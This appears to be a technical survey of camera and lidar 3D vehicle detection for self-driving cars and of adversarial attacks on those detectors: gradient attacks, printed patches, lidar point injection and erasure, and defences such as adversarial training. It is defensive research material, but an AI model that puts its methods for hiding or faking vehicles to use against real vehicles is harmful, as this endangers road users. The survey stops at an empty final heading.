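# Monocular and lidar 3D vehicle detection for autonomous driving, and how voxel and graph networks are attacked

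## The detection task, the data and the kinds of attack

3D object detection is the task of finding the objects around a vehicle and placing a box around each in three-dimensional space, using camera images, lidar measurements or both. In *Navigating Threats*, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) divide a self-driving system into four modules: perception (which includes 3D object detection), localisation (where the car is on its map), planning (what it should do next) and control (steering, throttle and brakes). Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, point out that planning mostly works from the output of perception rather than from raw sensor data. A wrong box can therefore make a car brake for a nonexistent vehicle or drive into a real one. Researchers who work on adversarial attacks study how somebody could cause such errors on purpose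 and how to prevent this.

### What a detector receives and returns

For each object, a detector returns a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), a box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Seven numbers define the box: three coordinates for its centre, its length, width and height, and its yaw, the angle of rotation around the vertical axis. Detectors for road scenes normally treat boxes as upright, so they don't output pitch or roll. The planning software discards boxes whose confidence score is below some cutoff. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, put the usual cutoff at 0.10 or 0.15. An attacker can therefore hide a car by pushing its score below the cutoff, even if the detector still produces a box for it.

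Cameras and lidar supply very different evidence for those seven numbers. A camera records edges, colour and light in fine detail, which helps with the class and with the position of an object in the image, but one image contains no direct measurement of distance. A lidar measures distance and little else. It sends out a short laser pulse in a known direction, waits for the echo, and converts the waiting time t into a range r:

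r = ct/2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and the division by two is there because the light travels out and back. If an echo arrives 10 nanoseconds later, the point is 1.5 m further away. Range and direction give one point in space, and a full sweep gives a point cloud, usually with the strength of each reflection.

Two properties of this measurement recur in the attack literature. First, the range depends only on timing, so a pulse from another light source that reaches the receiver at the right moment can produce a point where there is no object. Second, a lidar registers an object only if an echo returns, so an object that absorbs the pulse, is transparent or is too far away gives the same result as empty space, as Kim and Kaur note.

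Lidar data are also sparse, especially for distant objects, and a detector has to recognise a car both near and far away. In the nuScenes dataset, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) counted as many as 12,000 lidar points on an annotated object 3 m away, but no more than about 100 at 80 m.

### The datasets

Most attack experiments use one of three public driving datasets, in which human annotators have drawn the true boxes. KITTI, from 2012, is the oldest. Its benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation*, lists 7,481 training and 7,518 test point clouds with their images, and the annotations cover only objects in front of the car. nuScenes has annotations all around the car and adds five radars. The Waymo Open Dataset has by far the most labelled boxes, with about 12 million from lidar. The figures below come from the comparison in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun,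 Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the Waymo data.

| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 22 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Annotated lidar frames | 15,000 | 40,000 | 230,000 |
| Lidars / cameras | 1 / 4 | 1 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| Average points per frame | 120,000 | 34,000 | 177,000 |

The last row matters because a hundred false points make up a larger share of a nuScenes frame, which holds about a fifth as many points as a Waymo frame.

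### How researchers score a detector

A predicted box commonly counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose a car is 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high, which makes 12 cubic metres, and the predicted box has the right size and heading but sits 1 m too far forward. The boxes share 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 cubic metres and together cover 12 + 12 − 9 = 15, so the IoU is 0.6. On the Waymo data, researchers usually require at least 0.7 for vehicles, so this prediction would count as a miss, although a human would call it nearly right. To reach 0.7 for this car, the box can be off by at most about 0.7 m along the car's length or 0.35 m across it. A lidar range error of 0.7 m corresponds to an error of less than 5 nanoseconds in the pulse's round-trip time.

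KITTI's image benchmark also requires 70% overlap for cars, according to *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, but its boxes are 2D rectangles in the image. nuScenes instead matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues chose this because a small error in position leaves a pedestrian's box with no overlap, and because camera-only detectors make large errors in distance and would otherwise be hard to compare.

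Average precision (AP) summarizes a whole list of detections. Suppose a scene contains four cars and a detector returns five boxes. Sorted from highest to lowest confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of the real cars found so far.

| Boxes counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
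| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the precision curve, where each level of recall takes the best precision available at that recall or a higher one. In the notation of Sun and colleagues:

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

In the example, the best precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 after that, because the detector never found the fourth car. So AP = 100 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 68.75. mAP is the mean AP over classes. Each benchmark approximates the area in its own way. KITTI switched from 11 sampled recall levels to 40 in October 2019, so AP figures from before and after the switch are not comparable.

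### What an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is an ordinary input x (an image or a point cloud) plus a change δ that somebody has chosen to make the detector fail. Training a detector means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how far its output f(x) lies from the true labels y. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise that same number:

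maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is the attack budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value or coordinate may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few values can change a lot if the others change little. If the attacker wants a particular wrong output, such as a car in an empty lane, the attack minimizes the loss for that output instead of maximizing the loss for the correct one. For lidar, δ can be a small displacement of each point, but an attacker can also add or delete points, in which case the budget limits how many.

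Many attacks put a price on the change instead of a hard limit. Guesmi and Shafique give a typical formula for hiding an object in a point cloud, which the attacker makes as small as possible:

Σ −IoU(pᵢ, p\*) · log(1 − sᵢ) + λ Σ ‖δⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the candidate boxes pᵢ that the detector has placed on the target, each with confidence sᵢ, and p\* is the true box. A candidate with an IoU of 0.8 contributes 1.84 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.08 at a confidence of 0.1. The attacker can therefore reduce this sum by lowering the confidence of the boxes that fit best or by moving them off the car. The second sum penalizes every displacement δⱼ of a point, and λ, which they set to 0.1, determines the relative weight of the two sums.

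An attacker with access to the network can find δ using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows the direction to change each pixel or coordinate to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in 2014, computes this gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in that direction. Each change is tiny, but the effects add up over the 1.44 million pixels of a nuScenes image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves δ back to the nearest permitted value whenever the total change exceeds the budget. PGD needs more computation but usually finds a more damaging input, because the best direction may change as the input changes.

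Both methods come from work on images and fit lidar less well. Chandorkar and colleagues explain that lidar data are sparse, the physics of the sensor restricts which point clouds are possible, and many detectors begin by sorting points into cells, a step with no useful gradient. Scattered noise on single points often disappears in that step. Attacks on lidar detectors have therefore moved towards methods that suit point clouds.

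An attacker without access to the network's internals can search for a harmful input. The simplest search makes a random change to the input, runs the detector on it, keeps the change if the output got worse, and repeats. Square Attack is a refined version of this search, and genetic algorithms do something similar with a population of candidates, recombining the best ones. The attacker can also train a substitute network and use its gradients to craft an attack, though the attack may not work on the original detector.

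The evidence on how well such searches work is mixed. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) reports that Square Attack cut the mean IoU from 64.7 to 19.5 on a network that labels each lidar point with a class, a task related to detection. Chandorkar and colleagues ran a genetic black-box attack on four detectors, saw AP drop by less than 2.6% in most cases, and concluded that the models are robust to black-box attacks. That conclusion is too broad because it rests on one attack with a tight limit on how far points may move. It also leaves out attackers who make the lidar record the shape of a car without searching.

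### Goals, knowledge and routes

An attacker usually tries to hide a real vehicle, create a phantom one, or alter the box around a detected one. Hiding a vehicle can lead to a collision, and a phantom can cause emergency braking or a swerve. Moving a box combines both effects, because the true position becomes empty and a false one becomes occupied. A car that seems nearer than it is may trigger the brakes, and one that seems to be in another lane may get hit. Rotating a box can also mislead the planner, which uses heading to predict where a vehicle will go next. Chandorkar and colleagues found that, for objects still detected under attack, yaw estimates degraded disproportionately compared with position and size. An attacker may also try to make the detector assign the wrong class.

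Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights, and can compute gradients. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, perhaps the type of network. The term "black-box" covers two kinds of attacker. One can query the detector thousands of times and observe its answers. The other, who is the more realistic roadside threat, has never had contact with the detector and knows only how the lidar scans.

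Attacks also differ in how the change gets into the system. A digital attack edits the image or point cloud in memory, so it can move any point anywhere, and it is most useful for finding a detector's weaknesses. A signal attack directs light or electromagnetic interference at the sensor. Early equipment could inject about a hundred false points, and newer equipment can inject many thousands. Because the scanner sets the direction of each measurement, an attacker who changes the timing of a pulse mainly moves a point nearer or further along the beam. A physical attack uses an object, such as a printed pattern for a camera or an oddly shaped or reflective item for a lidar. It needs no electronics, but the object has to work from every angle and distance at which the car approaches. Attackers can also tamper with the training data, for instance by planting examples with a hidden trigger, but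 that happens before the system runs and is a separate subject.

### Why AP can hide an attack, and why success rates disagree

AP averages over every object in a dataset, but an attacker may care about only one. In the example above, a phantom box with lower confidence than the last correct detection leaves AP at 68.75. The same phantom at the top of the list lowers AP to 48.3, but the drop is this large only because the example has four cars. The Waymo data average more than 25 labelled vehicles per frame, so a single phantom would lower AP much less there.

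In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated signal attacks on Waymo recordings and tested nine detectors, including MSF-8f, which combines eight successive lidar frames. In the setting with a dense, stationary phantom car on the road, 54% of the phantoms produced a matching detection, yet the mAP of MSF-8f fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, so a reader who had only the mAP would conclude that nothing had happened. The drop was small partly because the attack was on only in alternate blocks of 32 frames. Erasing points reduced mAP more, though still modestly. When the simulated attacker erased a 20-degree sector around a chosen vehicle, the same detector missed 99% of the targets and its mAP fell to 70.7.

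AP does not capture some heading errors. nuScenes matches boxes by their centres, so a box rotated 90 degrees on the spot still counts as a perfect match. The nuScenes detection score, which *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes, partly corrects for this by combining mAP with several error terms in a weighted sum. A quarter turn lowers IoU to 0.33 for the 4 m car, but a half turn leaves it unchanged because a box that points backwards overlaps the true one completely. Sun and colleagues introduced APH, a variant of AP that weights each correct detection by the accuracy of its heading.

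An alternative is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error. This is the right thing to measure, but each study defines "attempt" and "error" in its own way. Zhang and colleagues count a phantom vehicle as a success if a detected box overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.7. They count a hidden vehicle as a success if no box reaches 0.7, which would include a vehicle whose box had only shifted by a metre and one that the detector would have missed without the attack. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude objects that the detector already missed on clean data, and count a correct detection with a confidence below 0.15 as a success for the attacker.

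Such choices do not matter greatly in the data of Chandorkar and colleagues. On Waymo, their rule and the usual one differ by at most 2 percentage points, and raising the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.25 increases the average success of their point-adding attack from 49.8% to 56.2%.

The attack budgets are a bigger obstacle to comparison because they are measured in different units. Zhang and colleagues inject between 100 and 1,000 points. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) measures its budget in frustums, the widening wedges of space behind small patches of the sensor's view, and reports 96.55% success on nuScenes with 20 of them. *LiDAR-SHIELD* sets ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits for its tests on point labelling. For detection, it reports the mAP under attack as a percentage of the clean mAP. There is no fixed conversion between these units, because the number of points in a frustum depends on the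 sensor and on what stands in the way.

Studies can even rank detectors in opposite orders. *LiDAR-SHIELD* finds that SECOND, a voxel network, keeps more of its accuracy under shifted coordinates than a pillar network does, while Chandorkar and colleagues find voxel networks more fragile than pillar networks under the same general kind of manipulation. The first study used KITTI and simulated scenes, and the second used nuScenes and Waymo with different detectors and attacks. The results don't show which of these differences explains the disagreement.

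## Locating a vehicle in 3D from a single image

*SMOKE* (Liu, Wu and Tóth, 2020) introduces a network that finds cars in a single camera image and puts a 3D box around each. On KITTI's test images, for cars of moderate difficulty, the network reaches an AP of 86.95% when the benchmark scores only the rectangle around the car in the image, but 9.76% when it scores the 3D box. The network finds most of the cars but misplaces them in space, mainly because a single image does not determine how far away a car is.

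### Why the distance is missing, and what a pixel is worth

A camera maps every point on a line through the lens to the same pixel. If a car doubled in size and moved twice as far away, it would look the same in the image. A detector therefore needs some knowledge from outside the image, such as how tall cars usually are, to estimate how far away a car is.

Suppose a car of height H stands at depth z (the distance along the camera's viewing direction) and is h pixels tall in the image. The car and its image form two similar triangles that meet at the lens, so h/f = H/z, where f is the focal length in pixels. Solving for depth gives

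z = fH/h

With a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall is 720 × 1.5 / 30 = 36 pixels tall at 30 m and 18 pixels tall at 60 m. The derivative of the formula shows what an error in h does:

Δz ≈ (fH/h²) · Δh = (z²/fH) · Δh

The error grows with the square of the distance. An error in H has a milder effect because it changes the depth by the same percentage at every range.

| | Car at 30 m | Car at 60 m |
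|---|---|---|
| Height in the image | 36 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Shift if h is wrong by 1 pixel | 0.8 m | 3.3 m |
| Shift if H is wrong by 0.1 m | 2 m | 4 m |

For a 4 m long car seen from directly behind, a one-pixel error is enough to miss the 0.7 IoU threshold beyond about 28 m. Errors in the car's height H are just as serious. *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows KITTI examples in which a 0.1 m height error moves the box by as much as 4 m. *Objects are Different* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2021) reports an average height error of 5.2% for its baseline network, which corresponds to a depth error of 1.6 m at 30 m.

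A depth error also moves the box sideways, because the detector computes the sideways position as x = (u − c)z/f, where u is the pixel column of the car's centre, c is that of the image centre, z is the depth and f is the focal length in pixels. If a car is 3.5 m to the left at 30 m and the detector places it at 33 m, the box ends up 3.85 m to the left. The box moves along the line of sight, so it still looks right when drawn on the image.

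### Which cues a network uses

Besides a car's height in the image, a network can use the point where the wheels meet the road. If the road is flat and the camera sits at height Y above it, a contact point y pixels below the horizon lies at depth z = fY/y. This formula requires the position of the horizon but not the size of the car. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, the numbers are the same as in the table: the contact point is 36 pixels below the horizon at 30 m and 18 pixels at 60 m. Tilting the camera by 0.08 degrees moves the horizon by one pixel, so even a small bump affects the depth estimate if the network does not correct for it. The vehicle's shape helps indirectly, because a network can learn that a van is taller than a hatchback and can estimate the heading from the visible sides.

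In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which of these cues affect the estimates of MonoDepth, a network that estimates a depth for every pixel. They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others to simulate distances up to three times the original. When they changed both the size and the position of a car, MonoDepth estimated the relative distance well. When they changed only the position, it slightly overestimated the distance and its estimates varied more. When they shrank the car but kept its ground contact point fixed, the estimated distance did not change.

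The researchers also cropped images at different heights to imitate a camera that tilts up or down. The road surface in MonoDepth's output moved only about 71% as far as it did in the image, so the estimated distance to cars changed with the tilt. MonoDepth relied more on edges than on colour. A car with its middle erased still appeared almost complete in the depth map as long as its bottom and side edges remained. MonoDepth did not detect a fridge or a dog pasted onto the road until the researchers added a dark shadow underneath.

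This result comes from one network trained on one dataset, in which the camera is always at the same height on the same car. It is a good reason not to assume that a network estimates distance from size, but it doesn't show that no network does. Some detectors must use size because z = fH/h is built into them.

### Direct regression of the box and its depth

SMOKE has no such formula for depth. Its network turns the image into a feature map at a quarter of the resolution, and two branches then work on that map. One produces a heatmap whose peaks mark the projected centres of the 3D boxes. The other outputs eight numbers for each peak: one for depth, two that correct the position of the centre, three for size, and the sine and cosine of the viewing angle. The depth follows from the first number, δ, as

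z = 28.01 + 16.32 · δ metres

The two constants are reference values for the depth of cars. A δ of 0.12 gives a depth of 30 m, and 1.96 gives 60 m. SMOKE then follows the line of sight through the centre pixel out to that depth. It obtains the size by scaling each dimension of an average car, which is 3.88 m long, by a factor between 0.61 and 1.65.

The depth estimate depends on the image only through δ. The design does not tie δ to the car's height or to the contact point, and the output does not show which cue the network used. An error of 0.05 in δ changes the depth estimate by 0.8 m at any range, whereas the effect of a one-pixel error in h grows with distance. Liu and colleagues still found that depth errors grow with distance, because a small image of a car contains less evidence for estimating δ.

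The other outputs also affect the box, so the researchers trained them with a loss on its eight corners. They computed the corners separately for the predicted heading, size and location, each time using true values for the rest, so that an error in one would not obscure the others. This raised validation AP from 10.5% to 12.9%.

FCOS3D works similarly but predicts boxes at every location of five feature maps with different resolutions. Its outputs include a class, the size, the offset to the projected centre, the rotation and, again, a single depth value (*Towards 3D Object Detection with 2D Supervision*, 2022).

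Direct regression is simple and fast. SMOKE takes 30 milliseconds per image on a 2017 graphics card, and engineers still use SMOKE today. *SpikeSMOKE* (2025) builds on it for devices with little computing power, and *A Stereo Visual SLAM System Using Object-Level Motion Estimation and Geometric Filtering* (2026) takes its 3D boxes from SMOKE, even though that system has two cameras.

### Depth from geometry, with an uncertainty

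GUPNet, the network of Lu and colleagues, computes depth from z = fH/h. It first finds the 2D box, which gives h, then crops the features inside that box and estimates the car's size and heading. For the true height H it outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ_H. The formula turns both into metres of depth:

mean depth = f · H/h, standard deviation = f · σ_H/h

GUPNet then adds a learned correction with its own uncertainty, and combines the two standard deviations as the square root of the sum of their squares. The training loss for depth is

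L = √2 · |z − z_true|/σ + log σ

If σ is too small, the first term magnifies every error, and if σ is too large, the second term grows. For a given error, the loss is lowest at σ = √2 · |z − z_true|, so the network learns to output a large σ where its errors tend to be large.

The uncertainty also determines whether the car stays in the output, because GUPNet multiplies the 2D box's confidence by exp(−σ). Suppose σ_H is 5 cm and the correction adds no uncertainty. At 30 m, σ is 1 m and the factor is 0.37, while at 60 m, σ is 2 m and the factor is 0.14, which is near the usual cutoff for a detection. An attacker could therefore hide a distant car by making its height harder to estimate, without moving the box.

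Tests with and without each component suggest that the uncertainty matters more than the projection formula. On KITTI's validation images, a version that regressed depth directly and learned an uncertainty scored 13.53% AP. Adding the formula while still learning the uncertainty separately gave 13.57%. Deriving the uncertainty from σ_H instead raised AP to 15.70%, and a training schedule that delays the depth loss until the height estimates are good raised it to 16.46%. *GUPNet++* (2023) develops this idea further.

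MonoFlex, the network of Zhang, Lu and Zhou, combines four estimates of depth. One comes from direct regression. The other three come from ten keypoints, which are the eight corners of the 3D box and the centres of its top and bottom faces. These keypoints form five vertical lines, and each line gives a depth fH/h, where f is the focal length, H is the car's height and h is the line's height in the image. The central line provides one estimate, and each pair of diagonally opposite edges provides another, the average of its two depths. MonoFlex then averages the four estimates, weighting each by 1/σ, where σ is its predicted uncertainty. If the estimates are 31, 29, 30 and 40 m with uncertainties of 1, 1, 2 and 4 m, the result is 30.9 m, whereas a plain average would be 32.5 m. A bad estimate from a corner hidden behind another car therefore has less effect on the result, provided that the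 network also gives it a large σ.

On validation images, direct depth regression with an uncertainty estimate reached 14.83% AP, keypoints with an uncertainty estimate reached 14.76%, and the combination reached 17.51%. Most of the gain came from training the estimators together, since the regressed depth alone scored 16.83% after joint training. The method treats the four depth estimates as independent, but the three from keypoints use the same estimated vehicle height H. If the network mistakes a car for a taller model, all three estimates increase by the same percentage, and weighting them against each other does not correct the error.

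### Lifting pixels into 3D

Other detectors estimate depth for each pixel instead of each car. In pseudo-lidar, a network produces a depth map, and software then places each pixel in 3D at its estimated depth along its line of sight. The resulting points have the format of a lidar point cloud, so a lidar detector can process them. Researchers first did this with stereo cameras, and *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019) identifies distant objects as the method's main weakness even with stereo.

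Weng and Kitani (2019), in *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud*, applied the idea to single images and found two characteristic faults. A car's points can be misplaced as a group, which shifts the box. Inaccurate depth at the car's outline can also leave a long tail of points behind it, which makes its size hard to estimate. To remove the tail, they lifted only the pixels that a segmentation network assigned to the car, instead of everything inside its 2D box. They also adjusted each 3D box until its projection matched the 2D detection. This catches some errors, but it misses a box that is too large and too far away by the same factor, because the projection still matches.

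All the distance information here comes from the depth map, and the lidar detector treats the map's values as measurements. Weng and Kitani also left the depth network unchanged while they trained the detector, so the depth network could not learn that errors on cars matter more than errors on trees. *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (Qian, Garg and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by training the two networks together.

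CaDDN, which Reading, Harakeh and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Depth Distribution Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, developed, avoids settling on one depth per pixel. It proceeds as follows:

1. For every location in the feature map, the network outputs a probability for each of a series of depth intervals, or bins.
2. It copies the image features into every bin along the line of sight, multiplied by that bin's probability. If a pixel has a probability of 0.7 for 30 m and 0.3 for 33 m, its features go to both places with those weights.
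3. It resamples the result into a regular grid of voxels and merges the voxels above each patch of ground, which gives a bird's-eye view.
4. The later layers of PointPillars, a lidar detector, find the boxes in this view.

The bins get wider with distance. If 80 of them covered 0 to 80 m, they would be about 1.2 m wide at 30 m and 1.7 m wide at 60 m. During training, lidar measurements supply the correct bin for each pixel, but the finished detector needs only the camera. Without this supervision, the features smear along the line of sight, which blurs the car's position.

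### Several cameras and a shared space

A vehicle with six cameras could run a single-image detector on each camera's image, but a lorry that spans two images would then get two partial boxes. Multi-camera detectors avoid this by combining features from all the images before predicting boxes. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, divide these detectors by whether they explicitly estimate depth.

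BEVDet is one of the methods that estimate depth explicitly. It uses these estimates to lift the features of every image, much as CaDDN does, and collects them in one bird's-eye view around the car. BEVDepth adds lidar supervision of the depth estimates. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, this raised mAP on nuScenes from 29.9% to 33.3% with the same type of image network and the same image size.

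DETR3D works in the opposite direction, from 3D space to the images. It starts with candidate objects, called queries, each with a provisional 3D position. The network projects each position into the images and uses the features there to correct the query. BEVFormer does something similar for each cell of a bird's-eye view and also reuses information from earlier images. PETR attaches a code for 3D position to the image features, so that the network can match queries to relevant features without projecting points.

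These detectors avoid depth-map errors because they don't use a depth map, but they still have to work out how far away each vehicle is. In DETR3D, two queries on the same line of sight, one at 30 m and one at 60 m, sample features from the same pixel. The network has to learn from those features which query should predict the car, and the available cues are again the car's size, its shape and its point of contact with the ground.

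The published scores don't show whether explicit depth helps. When Xie and colleagues ran the detectors without earlier images, PETR reached 40.4% mAP, against 34.7% for DETR3D and 34.6% for the larger BEVFormer. This setting puts BEVFormer at a disadvantage because its design relies on earlier images. With a smaller image network, PETR dropped to 31.7%, below BEVDepth, which used the same type of network and about a quarter as many pixels. But BEVDepth's training also corrected for rare classes, so its higher score may not be due to explicit depth alone.

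### Accuracy compared with lidar

The single-image detectors' scores below are for cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI's test images, at an IoU of 0.7 and with 40 recall levels. The MonoFlex score comes from Zhang, Lu and Zhou, and the others come from the table of Lu and colleagues.

| Detector | What carries the depth | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-lidar from one image (2019) | Depth map | 7.50% |
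| SMOKE (2020) | One regressed number per car | 9.76% |
| CaDDN (2021) | Probabilities over depth bins for each pixel | 13.41% |
| MonoFlex (2021) | Weighted mean of one regressed and three geometric depths | 13.89% |
| GUPNet (2021) | Height of the car and its uncertainty | 14.20% |

Weng and Kitani reported 21.0% for pseudo-lidar in their own paper, almost three times the figure in the table. That paper predates KITTI's switch from 11 to 40 recall levels, which alone can make a large difference. For example, MonoFlex scores 21.92% with 11 levels and 17.51% with 40 on the same validation images.

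Progress after 2021 was modest. In *AdvMono3D* (2023), Li, Liu and colleagues report scores between 12.3% and 17.1% for four detectors on KITTI images, before any attack. Lidar was already far ahead in 2019, when Weng and Kitani cited 86.5% for a lidar detector, against 13.6% for the best earlier single-image method. Both are probably bird's-eye-view scores, which ignore errors in height, since the same single-image method gets only 5.7% for 3D boxes elsewhere in their paper.

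The gap would seem smaller to a driver than it does under the strict threshold. When Lu and colleagues lowered the required IoU from 0.7 to 0.5, GUPNet's AP on validation images rose from 16.5% to 42.3%. If the predicted box for a 4 m car has the right size and heading, the lower threshold allows an error of 1.3 m along the car's length instead of 0.7 m.

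## Attacks on single-image 3D detection

An attacker can move a single-image detector's box by distorting any cue the detector uses to estimate distance. If an attack makes the network measure a car 30 m away as 34 pixels tall instead of 36, the formula z = fH/h gives a depth of 31.8 m. The flat-road formula gives the same result if the network places the contact point two pixels too high. If the network mistakes the car for a model that is 10% taller, the estimated depth is 33 m. For a 4 m car seen from behind, each of these errors makes the box miss the strict IoU threshold, even though the detector still finds the car.

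SMOKE and similar detectors regress depth without such a formula, so an attacker can't tell in advance which cue to distort. An attacker with access to the network can follow its gradient without knowing the cue.

### Small changes to every pixel

Li and colleagues designed Iterative Deterioration of Perception (IDP), an attack specifically for single-image 3D detectors. It resembles projected gradient descent (PGD) but alternates between a loss for the 2D box, a loss for the size, heading and centre of the 3D box, and a loss for depth.

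The depth loss has the same form as GUPNet's, so it depends on both the depth error and σ, the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the depth is already wrong by 2 m and σ is 1 m, the loss is 2.8. Halving σ raises it to 5.0, while doubling σ lowers it to 2.1. The attack therefore tends to lower σ when the depth is badly wrong, and GUPNet then gives the misplaced box a higher confidence score. If the depth is wrong by only 0.2 m, doubling σ from 1 m raises the loss from 0.3 to 0.8, and the lower confidence may cause the detector to miss the car. Both outcomes reduce AP, and Li and colleagues report only AP, so their results don't show how many cars the detectors missed and how many they misplaced.

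The researchers also tested adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images with the correct labels. They made these images with three attack steps and limited the changes to 3 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI images.

| Attack | GUPNet, normal training | GUPNet, adversarial training | The researchers' own model, adversarial training |
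|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM (one step) | 5.5% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| PGD | 2.2% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| IDP | 1.0% | 4.9% | 8.0% |

The other three detectors in the study fell to between 0.7% and 1.4% under IDP. Ordinary PGD already removes most of GUPNet's accuracy, so the special treatment of depth reduces it only slightly further in absolute terms. Adversarial training raises GUPNet's AP under IDP to less than a third of its original value and lowers its score on clean images by 2.8 points.

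Li and colleagues' own model also contains a module that removes adversarial noise and switches on at random. AP under IDP was 3.9% with neither the module nor the randomness, about 4% with either alone, and 8.0% with both. Part of this gain may come from the attacker not knowing whether the module is on. An attacker could average the gradient over both cases, but the attacks the researchers describe don't do this, so 8.0% may overstate the model's robustness.

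### Which camera detectors withstand attacks best

Xie and colleagues compared single-image networks with bird's-eye-view networks that estimate depth explicitly (BEVDet and BEVDepth) and with multi-camera networks that don't (DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer). They tried to change each object's predicted class in one set of attacks, and its predicted position, heading and speed in another. In both sets, they either changed all pixels slightly or pasted a visible patch over the centre of each object. The table shows mAP on nuScenes, averaged over several attack strengths. PGD-Det is an improved version of FCOS3D and is unrelated to the PGD attack.

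| Detector | Clean | Class, pixels | Position, pixels | Class, patch | Position, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| PGD-Det | 33.6% | 9.5% | 6.9% | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| BEVDet | 30.2% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 10.9% |
| BEVDepth | 33.8% | 7.3% | 14.6% | 5.8% | 14.1% |
| DETR3D | 34.9% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| PETR | 40.4% | 8.8% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
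| BEVFormer, single frame | 34.6% | 6.2% | 8.9% | 7.1% | 15.6% |

The clean scores come from the full validation set and the others from a small subset, so comparing detectors within a column is safer than calculating how much each detector's score dropped.

The first four detectors use the same type of image network, which makes them the fairest comparison. Bird's-eye-view detectors were no more robust to attacks on the predicted class, but they kept about twice as much mAP under attacks that used small pixel changes to disrupt the predicted position. This may be because FCOS3D takes an object's depth from a single number, while BEVDet and BEVDepth combine depth estimates from many pixels. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

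More accurate depth estimation also helped. Xie and colleagues report that with the smaller image network, the nuScenes detection score under attack was 40% higher for BEVDepth than for BEVDet, which has a different depth module. With the larger network, their results give a gain of 21%.

They also concluded that detectors without explicit depth estimation may be more robust. The evidence comes mostly from DETR3D, which is best in three of the four attack columns, and is weaker for depth-free detectors in general. PETR doesn't estimate depth explicitly either, yet it falls below BEVDepth in three of the four. DETR3D's input images also had about eight times as many pixels as BEVDepth's, which may explain part of its lead. Under AutoPGD, a stronger attack that adapts its step size, DETR3D kept 5.2% mAP, FCOS3D 5.1%, BEVDet 2.0% and PETR 0.9%.

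All of these attacks require access to the detector's internals. To simulate an attacker without that access, the researchers optimized one patch on a known detector, pasted it onto objects in new images, and ran other detectors on them. Patches made with single-image networks transferred best. One made with FCOS3D cut PETR's mAP to 6.8%, compared with 25.2% for a random pattern of the same size. It also cut DETR3D's mAP from 30.1% to 22.7%. Patches made with BEVDet or BEVDepth had little effect, even on the detectors used to make them.

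A patch also covers part of the object, so its effect needs to be compared with that of a random pattern. A patch made with PGD-Det on nuScenes and applied to KITTI images lowered that detector's score for objects of moderate difficulty from 54.5 to 37.2. A random patch lowered it to 44.4, so more than half of the loss came from covering the objects.

Detectors that also use earlier images can compensate for one attacked frame. BEVDepth's detection score under attack rose from 0.149 to 0.214 when it also used an untouched earlier frame. Attacking every frame removed this advantage for the larger BEVFormer, which scored 0.159 with single images and 0.145 with a sequence. The smaller BEVFormer still benefited from the sequence, so errors don't always accumulate across frames.

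A physical object is in view for many frames, so the second case is more realistic. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) optimized objects to look consistent from different viewpoints and over time, which degraded several bird's-eye-view detectors. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) likewise targeted both current and past observations to hide traffic cones. Adversarial training can help here too. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 500 images of camouflaged vehicles restored much of the lost performance. But the training and test images came from the same attack, so this doesn't show protection against a different one.

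### Printed patches and whole-car textures

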